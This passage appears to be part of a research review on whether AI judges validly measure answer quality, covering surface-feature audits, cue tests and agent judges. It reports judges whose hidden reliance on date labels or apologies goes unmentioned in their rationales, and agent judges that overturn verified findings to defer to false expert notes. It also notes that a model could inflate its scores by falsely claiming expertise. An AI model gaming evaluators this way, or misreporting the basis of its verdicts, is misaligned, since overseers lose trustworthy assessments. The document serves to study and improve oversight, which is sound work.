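In all these cases, a score matches the labels on one set of items, and people take this as evidence that it measures some underlying quality. Cronbach and Meehl examined this inference in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They focused on qualities such as anxiety and intelligence, which have no definitive measurement. If there were one, called a criterion, a psychologist could validate a new test just by comparing the two.

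Cronbach and Meehl argued that without a criterion, the psychologist needs a theory of how the construct relates to observable things, and has to check the theory's predictions. Groups that differ in the construct should get different scores. Scores should change after events that change the construct, and stay stable otherwise. Psychologists should also watch how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a maths test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't mean they are bad at maths. Anthropic's check that Bloom could pick out models instructed to flatter users is evidence from groups known to differ.

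Much of the disagreement about AI judges is about whether human verdicts define the quality being judged. If "helpful" just means "what these raters prefer", then a judge that predicts their preferences is measuring helpfulness, however it does so. Few people hold this position consistently, though it is coherent. Developers try to correct raters who favour long answers, which would make no sense if the raters' preferences defined helpfulness. The position is even harder to defend for correctness or harmfulness, because raters can be wrong about whether a proof is valid or a chemical recipe would work.

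### Agreement as convergent evidence

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a practical way to check what a score measures. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different measures of the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation between measures of different traits. To get both, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

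In this invented example, people and an AI judge both score a set of answers for correctness and writing quality. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a method's scores correlate with a repeat of the same measurement. The bold numbers measure how well the judge and the people agree on the same trait.

| | People: correctness | People: writing | Judge: correctness | Judge: writing |
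|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: correctness | (0.85) | | | |
| People: writing | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: correctness | **0.50** | 0.80 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: writing | 0.48 | **0.85** | 0.90 | (0.95) |

The judge's correctness scores correlate at 0.80 with people's writing scores but only 0.50 with people's correctness scores, so they match the wrong trait better. A developer who asked only about correctness would see just the 0.50 and might report moderate agreement. The judge also barely distinguishes the two traits. Its scores for them correlate at 0.90, compared with 0.60 for people's scores.

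Well-written answers in this set are often correct, so people's scores for writing and correctness correlate at 0.60. If the judge's correctness scores were related to people's correctness scores only through writing, we would expect a correlation of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. That is nearly all of the observed 0.50, so correctness itself appears to add little. The judge would therefore be of little use on correct answers that are badly written or wrong answers that are well written.

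Agreement with human raters, however high, is only convergent evidence. Page's creativity results had the same gap as the developer's report. He showed how well the proxes predicted each trait, but not whether the predicted creativity scores matched the teachers' creativity ratings better than their style ratings.

Agreement with humans may not even be especially strong convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske wanted the two methods to be as different as possible, because similar methods can share errors. They regarded agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, not validity. A person and a language model read the same text, and developers have usually trained the model on human writing and preferences. Running an answer's code is much less like reading it, so agreement with the result would be better evidence that a judge measures correctness.

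Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. They recommend checking a model's outputs against human judgment, but add that comparing several human judges, AI judges and other data sources increases confidence in the findings without proving that any one judge is valid.

### What validity belongs to

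Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in his 1989 chapter "Validity" that validity belongs to interpretations and uses of a test's scores, not to the test itself. ETS's policy on the GRE fits this view. Powers and colleagues had concluded that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in a high-stakes exam, but ETS uses it to catch careless human scores, which is much less demanding. Similarly, evidence that a judge can pick out transcripts worth a second look doesn't show that developers can use its scores as rewards in training.

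Messick also distinguished two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as e-rater's scores did by not accounting for whether an essay made sense. Or it can reflect something outside the construct, as e-rater's scores did by giving too much weight to length. The difference matters because removing the bias towards length would not have enabled e-rater to identify a good argument.

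Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought this approach had made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they proposed that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand. Correlations can support such a causal claim but cannot replace it. The invented length judge would not be a valid measure of quality, however often it agreed with raters, because quality affects its verdicts only through length.

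Under this definition, we can test whether correctness causes the verdict by changing only the correctness of an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues based their two-sided test of judges on this idea.

The requirement that the attribute exists is also a problem for some judges. Whether an answer to a maths question is correct is a matter of fact, but it is much less clear that "overall quality" on a scale from 1 to 10 is a single attribute. It may be a mixture of accuracy, tone and usefulness that raters weigh differently. If so, Borsboom and colleagues' definition implies that nothing could validly measure it, and the developer should test a separate judge for each component.

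### Four assumptions about AI judges

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), because algorithms increasingly scored people on qualities nobody can observe directly, such as their risk of committing another crime. They divided construct validity into seven kinds. The table applies each to a judge that scores answers for correctness.

| Kind of validity | What it would mean for a judge of correctness |
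|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible |
| Content | The judge covers all of correctness, including facts, reasoning and arithmetic |
| Convergent | The scores correlate with other measures of correctness, such as experts' ratings |
| Discriminant | The scores don't follow a different quality, such as good writing |
| Predictive | Answers with high scores hold up later, for instance when someone runs the code |
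| Hypothesis | The scores fit what we already know, such as that models do better with a textbook at hand |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects |

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) used this framework to examine four assumptions they found in widely cited papers on AI judges.

Chehbouni and colleagues start by examining the assumption that AI judges can stand in for human raters. Early papers supported it mainly with convergent evidence, comparing judges' scores with human scores from existing benchmarks. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores may not be valid either. Their main example is SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. Its human raters followed a written definition of fluency and scored five summaries at a time from 1 to 5. Later papers used SummEval to validate AI judges, but had the judges score one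 summary at a time from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or pick the better of two. One paper replaced the definition with its own, and another gave none.

A judge could still be measuring fluency under all these conditions, and a high correlation despite different scales is reassuring in one way. The missing definitions are more worrying, because a judge that was never told what fluency meant may match the human scores by responding to general quality, which correlates with fluency in most summaries.

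There is direct evidence against the assumption that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion rather than the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. This is the same failure as in the invented matrix, but in real judges. They also note that researchers have checked whether judges' rationales are coherent and consistent, but not whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict. A coherent rationale gives a verdict only face validity, meaning that the verdict looks plausible.

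They worry about the assumption that judges make evaluation scalable, because developers now use closely related models to write training data, train other models and grade the results. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so a model's score may rise partly because it is becoming more like the judge. The score would then no longer predict how well the model does its actual task. They also cite a finding that adding an apology can lead a safety judge to classify unsafe text as harmless.

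Finally, they question whether AI judges are still cheap once we count lost income for crowd workers, energy use and social biases. Whether this bears on validity depends on the theory of validity. Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. For Borsboom and colleagues, a judge that puts people out of work may be bad to use but can still measure correctness well. Bias against certain groups is different, because a judge that scores the same answer lower when its author seems to be a woman is also measuring the wrong thing.

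*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper based on a qualitative review, without new experiments. It gives good evidence that researchers had rarely looked beyond convergent validity, but it doesn't show how many judges would fail other tests of validity. Much of the work it cites tested models from 2023 and 2024.

### Do human raters meet this standard?

A defender of validation by agreement could also object that these tests set a double standard, because human raters would fail them too. Researchers rarely compute a multitrait-multimethod matrix for a group of crowd workers, or change one fact in an answer to see whether the workers notice. ETS has acknowledged that there is little research on what raters think as they score essays.

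The objection is largely right about human raters. In one ETS study, adding information about essay content to e-rater barely improved its match with human scores, and the researchers concluded that the raters had not given content much weight. But agreement still doesn't prove validity. If we don't know what the human scores measure, we learn even less about what the judge measures from its agreement with them. ETS drew the same conclusion about programs built to copy human ratings.

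There is also evidence for requiring more proof from an AI judge than from a human one. On the trick essays, agreement between human raters hardly fell, while e-rater's agreement with them fell sharply. AI judges read text much better than e-rater did, but the 100 copies of BERT show that models with the same test score can behave very differently on new items. A good score on ordinary items therefore justifies less confidence in a model than in a person.

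An AI judge's errors can also affect more scores than a human rater's. On important exams, more than one person typically scores each response and any discrepancies are resolved, so one rater's odd preferences have a limited effect. A single AI judge often scores everything. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge in Bloom, any shortcut that Opus 4.1 relied on could have affected every score, and scoring more conversations would not have averaged out the resulting errors.

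## How well could a judge score by reading only surface features?

Gururangan and colleagues had shown that a classifier could do well at language inference without access to the premise. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on label sets used to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on the surface features of answers and measured how many labels they recovered. If length and punctuation can predict most of the labels, a judge's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that it measures anything beyond such features.

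### The audit

Chen and colleagues used three predictors, none of which receives the question. All are based on logistic regression, which finds the weighted combination of features that best predicts a label. The first receives only the number of words in an answer. The second receives ten simple statistics, such as the number of line breaks and the rates of digits, capital letters and hedges like "might". The third receives up to 20,000 different sequences of three to five characters.

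They trained each predictor on part of a label set and tested it on the rest. They kept answers from the same source on the same side of the split, so that a predictor couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic. When they retrained the predictors on shuffled labels, kappa stayed below 0.03, close to the 0 expected by chance. The table gives the results for pairs of answers, where guessing would recover 50% of the labels.

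| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels recovered | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.348 |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.249 |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.248 |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.095 |
| A set on scientific claims | How each answer was generated | 5,078 | 99.6% | 0.993 |

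These predictors capture slightly more than surface features. Sequences of up to five characters include whole words such as "not" and "sorry", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such sequences carry some content. They don't report which predictor did best on each set.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a classifier on answer length alone, and it recovered 62% of the labels on MT-Bench. Length therefore probably accounts for most of the 67.4%. The same method recovered 52% on JudgeBench, which is labelled for objective correctness, and 49% on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences published by Anthropic. On RewardBench 2 it recovered 96%, but Chen and colleagues' predictors, one of which also used length, recovered only 62.4%. The two figures can't both be right for the same pairs. The two groups may have built their pairs differently, but neither paper explains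 the conflict.

MT-Bench's human votes were the easiest labels to recover among the public sets, although Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to recover than labels that come from how a pair was built. Either the voters favoured long answers or the longer answers in that set really were better, and the audit can't show which.

### Validation power

A recovery rate of 67% means more on some sets than on others. If people agree with the labels 95% of the time, a good judge has plenty of room to do better than the surface predictor. If people agree with them only 70% of the time, it has almost none. Chen and colleagues call this room validation power:

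validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

They define both terms as chance-corrected agreement. In the invented set of 100 pairs, where raters tend to prefer longer answers, two raters agree on 82.8% of pairs and the length judge agrees with a rater on 84%, so validation power is slightly negative even before correcting for chance. Agreement with those raters therefore can't show that a judge does more than compare lengths.

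Chen and colleagues don't calculate validation power for the public sets because they lack a human ceiling for those sets. Zheng and colleagues provide a rough ceiling for MT-Bench, where two voters agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie. That gives a validation power of about 14 percentage points, or 0.27 in kappa (0.62 − 0.35). Any such figure is an upper limit, since a better surface-only predictor might predict more of the labels correctly.

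Validation power also depends on whether the predictor sees one answer at a time or two. Suppose answers range from 20 to 2,000 words, and each correct answer is ten words shorter than the wrong answer paired with it. A predictor can then tell almost nothing from the length of a single answer, but if it sees both, it can be right every time by picking the shorter one. Developers should therefore run the audit in the same format they will use for the judge.

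Chen and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal in practice whether predictors receive single answers or pairs. With single answers, their predictors had kappas between 0.07 and 0.30 on the public sets, which the researchers describe as looking healthy. With pairs, the predictors recovered 55% to 67% of labels. But much of this contrast comes from comparing kappas with percentages. When both are measured in kappa, the score rises from 0.30 for single answers to 0.35 for pairs on MT-Bench, but falls from 0.30 to 0.25 on RewardBench and from 0.22 to 0.10 on RM-Bench.

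The drop on RM-Bench is odd. Half of its answers are correct, so a kappa of 0.22 means the predictor classified 61% of single answers correctly. Choosing whichever answer in a pair the predictor scores higher should work at least about as well. The 54.7% for pairs therefore probably understates how well surface features predict which answer is correct in RM-Bench.

### How surface cues get into the labels

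*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) shows how a benchmark can unintentionally let a judge score well by reading only surface features. It assembled pairs of answers from existing datasets so that one was better for a clear reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. In 447 maths pairs, the correct answer is a human reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model. A judge that can tell human writing from a model's could get all of these right without checking any maths.

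The safety pairs allow a different shortcut. A judge that always prefers refusals would be right 66% of the time, because the better answer is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs. In the other 250, the better answer is a helpful reply to a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

RewardBench also has a length cue, created by a rule meant to stop judges from succeeding by preferring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. The released set doesn't always meet this requirement, as the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs. But it is shorter or equally long in the other 59.7%, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right on about that share of pairs.

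The exact figure may be a little lower, because 59.7% is the share of pairs where the better answer is not longer, which counts pairs of equal length as successes. There could be quite a few of these, since 984 pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and a bug need not change the length.

RM-Bench controls for style by varying it deliberately. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes a set of about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect answers. Each set of three contains a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three pairs, the plainer style in three and the same style in three. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would get three right, get three wrong and have to guess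 on the rest, for an expected score of 50%.

This design also lets researchers score the three kinds of pair separately. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer.

The set with 99.6% recovery is an extreme case. Some of the same researchers built it to test whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Its labels record the conditions under which a model generated each answer, and the preferred answers all fall within a narrow range of lengths. The labels may well be correct, but a judge could agree with nearly all of them without comparing any claim with its evidence.

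A mistake in the code can have the same effect. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a preprocessing problem in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning preferences. The problem left a formatting trace that distinguished the two answers in every pair. LoRe's accuracy was about 98% with the trace and 59% without it, and the lower figure was no better than that of the reward model LoRe started from. Testing on held-out pairs had not revealed the problem because those pairs contained the same trace.

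### How 21 judges compare with the surface predictors

Even if surface features predict the labels, a judge may not be using them. Chen and colleagues also trained their predictors on labels from the same set as the test items, an advantage most judges lack. When they trained predictors on one set and tested them on another, which they could do for only two combinations, kappa fell to 0.16 and 0.11. Much of what the predictors learned was therefore specific to one set, and a general-purpose model that was never trained on those labels would have no obvious way to have learned it.

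Norman and colleagues measured agreement for 21 judge models from nine providers, ranging from Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks. They also repeated judgments to check consistency and swapped the order of answers to look for bias, for 118 runs in total. Where possible, they turned off or limited the reasoning that some models do before answering, so those models might do better in normal use.

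The table compares their results with those of the surface-only predictors. The figure for JudgeBench is Mukherjee and Sitaram's and uses only length.

| Benchmark | Items judged | Surface-only predictor | Agreement, 21 judges | Kappa, 21 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 67.4% | 78.8–85.1% | 0.38–0.51 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 62.4% | 82.9–95.6% | 0.62–0.90 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 52% | 64.5–96.4% | 0.27–0.88 |

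Every judge beat the surface predictor by at least 11 points on MT-Bench and 20 points on RewardBench, so no judge can be relying only on the features the predictor used.

The judges could still be relying heavily on surface features. The surface predictor is wrong on 32.6 of every 100 MT-Bench pairs. A judge with 85% agreement might match the voters on all of the other 67.4 pairs but on only 17.6 of these 32.6, or 54%, which is barely better than chance. A judge that matched the voters on 85% of the pairs the predictor gets right and 85% of those it gets wrong would have the same overall agreement.

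### Why kappa is so much lower than agreement

GPT-5.4-mini's kappa of 0.38 on MT-Bench, shown in the table, isn't comparable with the surface predictor's 0.35, because Chen and colleagues' pairs have no ties, while Norman and colleagues' kappas appear to include them. The small gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show that the judge is hardly better than the surface predictor.

This also explains much of what Norman and colleagues call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad. The earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro example showed that chance agreement among three labels is too small to account for such a gap.

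In Zheng and colleagues' original results, GPT-4 agreed with voters 85% of the time without ties but 66% with them. If the three labels are equally common, 66% agreement gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.49, which is within Norman and colleagues' range. Including ties would then account for 0.19 of the drop from 0.85 to 0.49, and correcting for chance would account for the other 0.17.

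Two human voters agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which by the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.45. The judges' kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 are therefore roughly the same as those between people. If there were no ties and the better answer appeared equally often in each position, the judges' kappas would be about 0.58 to 0.70, which is the range to compare with the surface predictor's 0.35.

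### Similar agreement, different abilities

More worryingly, Norman and colleagues found that the ranking of judges changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

The ranks exaggerate the changes. All 21 judges are within about six points on MT-Bench, and each agreement figure has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, so small errors can move a judge several places. But the differences on JudgeBench are far too large to be noise. On MT-Bench, Llama agreed with voters 84.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. On JudgeBench, Llama chose the correct answer 66.4% of the time and Gemini 96.4%. A developer with only the MT-Bench figures would have thought the two judges about equally good.

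Surface cues may be part of the reason, since length helps predict the labels on MT-Bench but hardly does on JudgeBench. Other differences between the benchmarks are also plausible explanations. MT-Bench has many easy pairs, and its labels record which answer voters preferred, while JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct. Norman and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations.

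### Testing judges where the cue is wrong

Researchers can test whether a judge uses a cue by scoring the judge separately on pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video.

A predictor given only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.8 out of 100. A judge trained on the task, with access to the text, video and sound, scored 66.8. (The scores are weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy.) The judge did not receive the models' names, but it could have inferred them from the writing. A simple classifier that counted words identified which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time.

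The judge and the predictor may work differently even if their overall scores are similar, because they could be right about different pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the 552 of 1,625 pairs in which the human rater had preferred the description by the model that usually loses. The trained judges scored only 20 to 42 on these, when random guessing would score about 50. They chose the usual winner's description 63% to 80% of the time. Judges given only the text did about as well on the whole benchmark as judges also given the video, so there was little sign that any of them checked the descriptions against the video.

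These results probably overstate how much the judges relied on style. Only one person labelled each pair, so some labels are mistakes, and choosing pairs where the label goes against the usual winner picks up many of those mistakes. Even a judge that understood the videos perfectly would disagree with the mistaken labels. The judges were also small models, with about seven billion parameters.

The adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, avoids this selection problem because its designers made the worse answer look better. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight models as judges on it. On average, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when each pair was judged in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. Their median agreement on the easy part of the benchmark was 89%. These judges were clearly relying on superficial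 features, although stronger proprietary models may do better.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested whether the judges lacked the information to choose correctly. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each judge's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The probes recovered 84.6% of the labels on average, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length. With shuffled labels, they recovered 50.7%. So the judges' verdicts did not reflect all the information in their activations about which answer was better.

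They caution that finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it. Chen and colleagues' audit has the same limit, since it shows only what a judge could use. Direct evidence that a judge uses a feature requires an intervention, and Mukherjee and Sitaram carried one out for length. They removed the part of each judge's activations that tracked length. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges' agreement with the human labels did not change.

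## Do verdicts move with cues that should not matter?

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for reliance on length by altering a judge's activations, which requires access to the model's weights. A cue test can be used on any judge, and for almost any surface cue, because it only changes the text the judge receives. Researchers add, remove or swap the cue, leave the substance alone, and check whether the verdict changes.

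### How a cue test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fake citation influences a judge that compares answers for correctness. A careful test has four steps.

1. Run the judge on the original pairs and record its verdicts.
2. Run it again on the same pairs without changing anything, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Add the citation to one answer in each pair and run the judge again. Then do the same with the citation on the other answer.
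4. Subtract the share of verdicts that changed in step 2 from the share that changed in step 3.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain rerun from the share that change with the citation, and call the difference the excess. If 12% of verdicts change with the citation and 4% change on a plain rerun, the excess is 8 points. The rerun is necessary because models don't always repeat their answers, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

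Step 3 covers both answers because a judge that rewards citations makes mistakes when the worse answer has one, while a judge that distrusts them makes mistakes when the better answer has one. Testing only one answer would miss one of these kinds of mistake. A placebo, such as a neutral sentence of the same length, shows whether the judge is responding to the citation or just to extra text.

Researchers can also remove an existing cue, for instance by deleting the apology from answers that begin with one. This is harder, because the items have to contain the cue and the edited answers still have to make sense. But it tests a cue that occurs in real data.

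The easiest method is to measure whether verdicts correlate with a cue that varies naturally, such as length, without editing the answers. A correlation doesn't show that the judge uses the cue, because if longer answers are often better, a judge that responds only to quality will often choose the longer one.

### Labels for source and date

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added an invented label to each text, for example dating one text in a pair to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels and ran the judge again.

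GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when that explanation was labelled 2025, and in 42 when it was labelled 1950. Marioriyad and colleagues report this 30-point difference as the verdict shift rate. They define the rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the numbers they publish are net differences. The true share of flips may be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 verdicts had moved towards the newer label and 5 away from it, the net difference would still be 30.

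Gemini shifted towards newer explanations by 16 points. GPT-4o also preferred explanations from an "expert" to those from an unknown source, by 18 points. On stories, both judges preferred "human" authors to language models, GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 22. On explanations, this preference was only 4 and 6 points, a net change of a few verdicts that may be chance.

The cue acknowledgement rate, the share of rationales that explicitly mention the cue, was zero in every condition. The judges' rationales instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

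*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the percentage-point shifts on stories for three kinds of label and the highest acknowledgement rate among the three.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated | Highest acknowledgement |
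|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects in no consistent direction.

Some judges mentioned the labels much more often when they compared explanations. Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its rationales and Gemma in 58%. But these mentions were a poor guide to whether a judge used a label. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on explanations, although that label moved its verdicts by only 3 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, even though it moved the model's verdicts by 30 points.

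The acknowledgement rate is flawed because it covers all rationales. If a label changes 30 verdicts in 100, it may not have influenced the other 70, and their rationales can be accurate without mentioning it. Counting mentions only where the verdict changed would be more informative. This hardly matters for GPT-4o and the date labels, where the rate was exactly zero.

Some of these labels arguably should matter. A judge can't check every fact in an explanation, so an expert author is some evidence that the explanation is right, and an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. This defence is reasonable for explanations but weak for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the newer date was 71 points. Even for explanations, the label is useful evidence only if it is true, and a model could get a better score by falsely claiming to be an expert.

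*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge two paraphrases of the same summary. A single model had written both, but one was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarization program. Because the paraphrases shared a source and a writer, the judges had less reason to follow the labels. When told after each verdict that the labels had been the wrong way round, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

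This doesn't show that the labels alone caused the changes. Models often change their answer when someone questions it, so the experiment needed a control in which the judge decided again without new labels. The two texts were also nearly identical, so there was little reason to stick to the first choice.

Tapwal and colleagues also report a "label anchoring" score, which is easy to misread. Correct labels produced the maximum score, 1.00, in all five judges. The score is the fraction of the net movement in verdicts that goes in the label's direction. These judges almost never declared a tie, so any movement had to be towards the label or away from it, and the score had to be 1 or 0. A judge that changed a single verdict in the label's direction would also have scored 1.00.

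Tapwal and colleagues had more success when they made judges write down evidence for each criterion before scoring. These judges revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. But they had called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties without labels, so they had few preferences to revise. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, but the result doesn't show whether the method would help when one text is better.

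### Apologies in safety judgments

Safety judges are a more worrying case because a common surface cue is correlated with safe answers. Models often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge could do well on many label sets by looking for apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The copy was otherwise identical, including any harmful content. The judges could declare a tie, which was always the right verdict.

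GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 points, so it almost always called that copy safer. Ten of the 11 judges had a net preference of at least 39 points for or against the apology.

The effect was much smaller in a second test, which used pairs of answers from different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. For GPT-4 Turbo, the change was 15 points. A cue has more influence when a judge has little else to base a verdict on, but 15 points is enough to reverse a comparison between two similar models.

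The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with the majority of the human raters. The table compares six of the judges. Positive numbers indicate a preference for the apology.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Net preference between near-identical copies | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76 | 12 |
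| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 1 |

The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus's verdicts, but that model was tied for the lowest agreement with people. A developer who chose a judge by agreement would have rejected the one least affected by this cue. Across all 11 judges, agreement correlates at about 0.5 with the size of the preference in the copy test. With so few judges, the correlation could be due to chance, and much of it comes from Command R Plus. But there is no sign that choosing judges by agreement filters out the ones that respond to apologies.

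Some expected biases did not appear. Lengthening an answer without adding information changed win rates by at most about two points. Fake citations tended to make judges trust an answer less. Swapping the order of the answers had the largest effect in the second test, at up to 29 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three judges with different biases and took a majority vote. This panel was more robust than most single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts.

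### Judges that can check the facts

A judge that only reads text may have no better evidence than a label. Newer agent judges can run code, query databases and inspect files, so they should have less reason to rely on someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges stick to their own findings.

Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) received transcripts of AI agents' work, along with tools for examining the results, and judged whether each agent had completed its task. Automatic checks determined the correct answers. Each judge assessed each item three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then repeated the assessments with a note added to its instructions. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict.

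False notes overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on all five datasets, and up to 40% of them depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but still failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Unlike GPT-4o with the date labels, this judge acknowledged the cue.

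The researchers then varied the note's wording, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge was given a list of possible errors and marked the ones it found. It marked far more errors when the note asserted that an error was present than when the note asked it to check for the same error. Confident notes had more effect than hedged ones, and notes attributed to a domain expert had more effect than notes attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, so the judge was responding to the claim and not just to the mention of an expert.

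Even a weak note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, classify how the harmful reversals happened. In 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated much as before, reached the same conclusion, and then changed its verdict to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped their search early or invented evidence. Both Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in longer investigations, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). This may be because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

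Trusting a note can help. A correct note led Sonnet to fix a wrong verdict 30% of the time, while a false note overturned a correct verdict 18% of the time. Sonnet was therefore somewhat more likely to accept a true note than a false one, although the cases it initially got wrong were probably more borderline. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

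These results matter for oversight because real evaluation prompts often include notes from a cheaper first check or an earlier reviewer. If the label set has no such notes, a developer cannot use high agreement on it to predict how the judge will respond to them.

### Have newer judges stopped using these cues?

Most of the judges in the label and apology experiments are from 2024 or earlier. The main evidence that newer judges are better comes from Norman and colleagues, who measured two biases in their 21 judges on MT-Bench.

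Norman and colleagues measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011. They concluded that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, but cautioned that they had tested only one prompt format.

These correlations are too small to be plausible. Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier correctly predicted 62% of MT-Bench's human labels from length alone. Suppose that voters chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and that a judge agrees with them 85% of the time, whether or not they chose the longer answer. The judge will choose the longer answer in 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.15, or 58%, of pairs. Its verdicts will then have a correlation of about 0.17 with which answer is longer, even though length doesn't influence them. The judge would have to be biased against long answers to get a correlation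 near zero.

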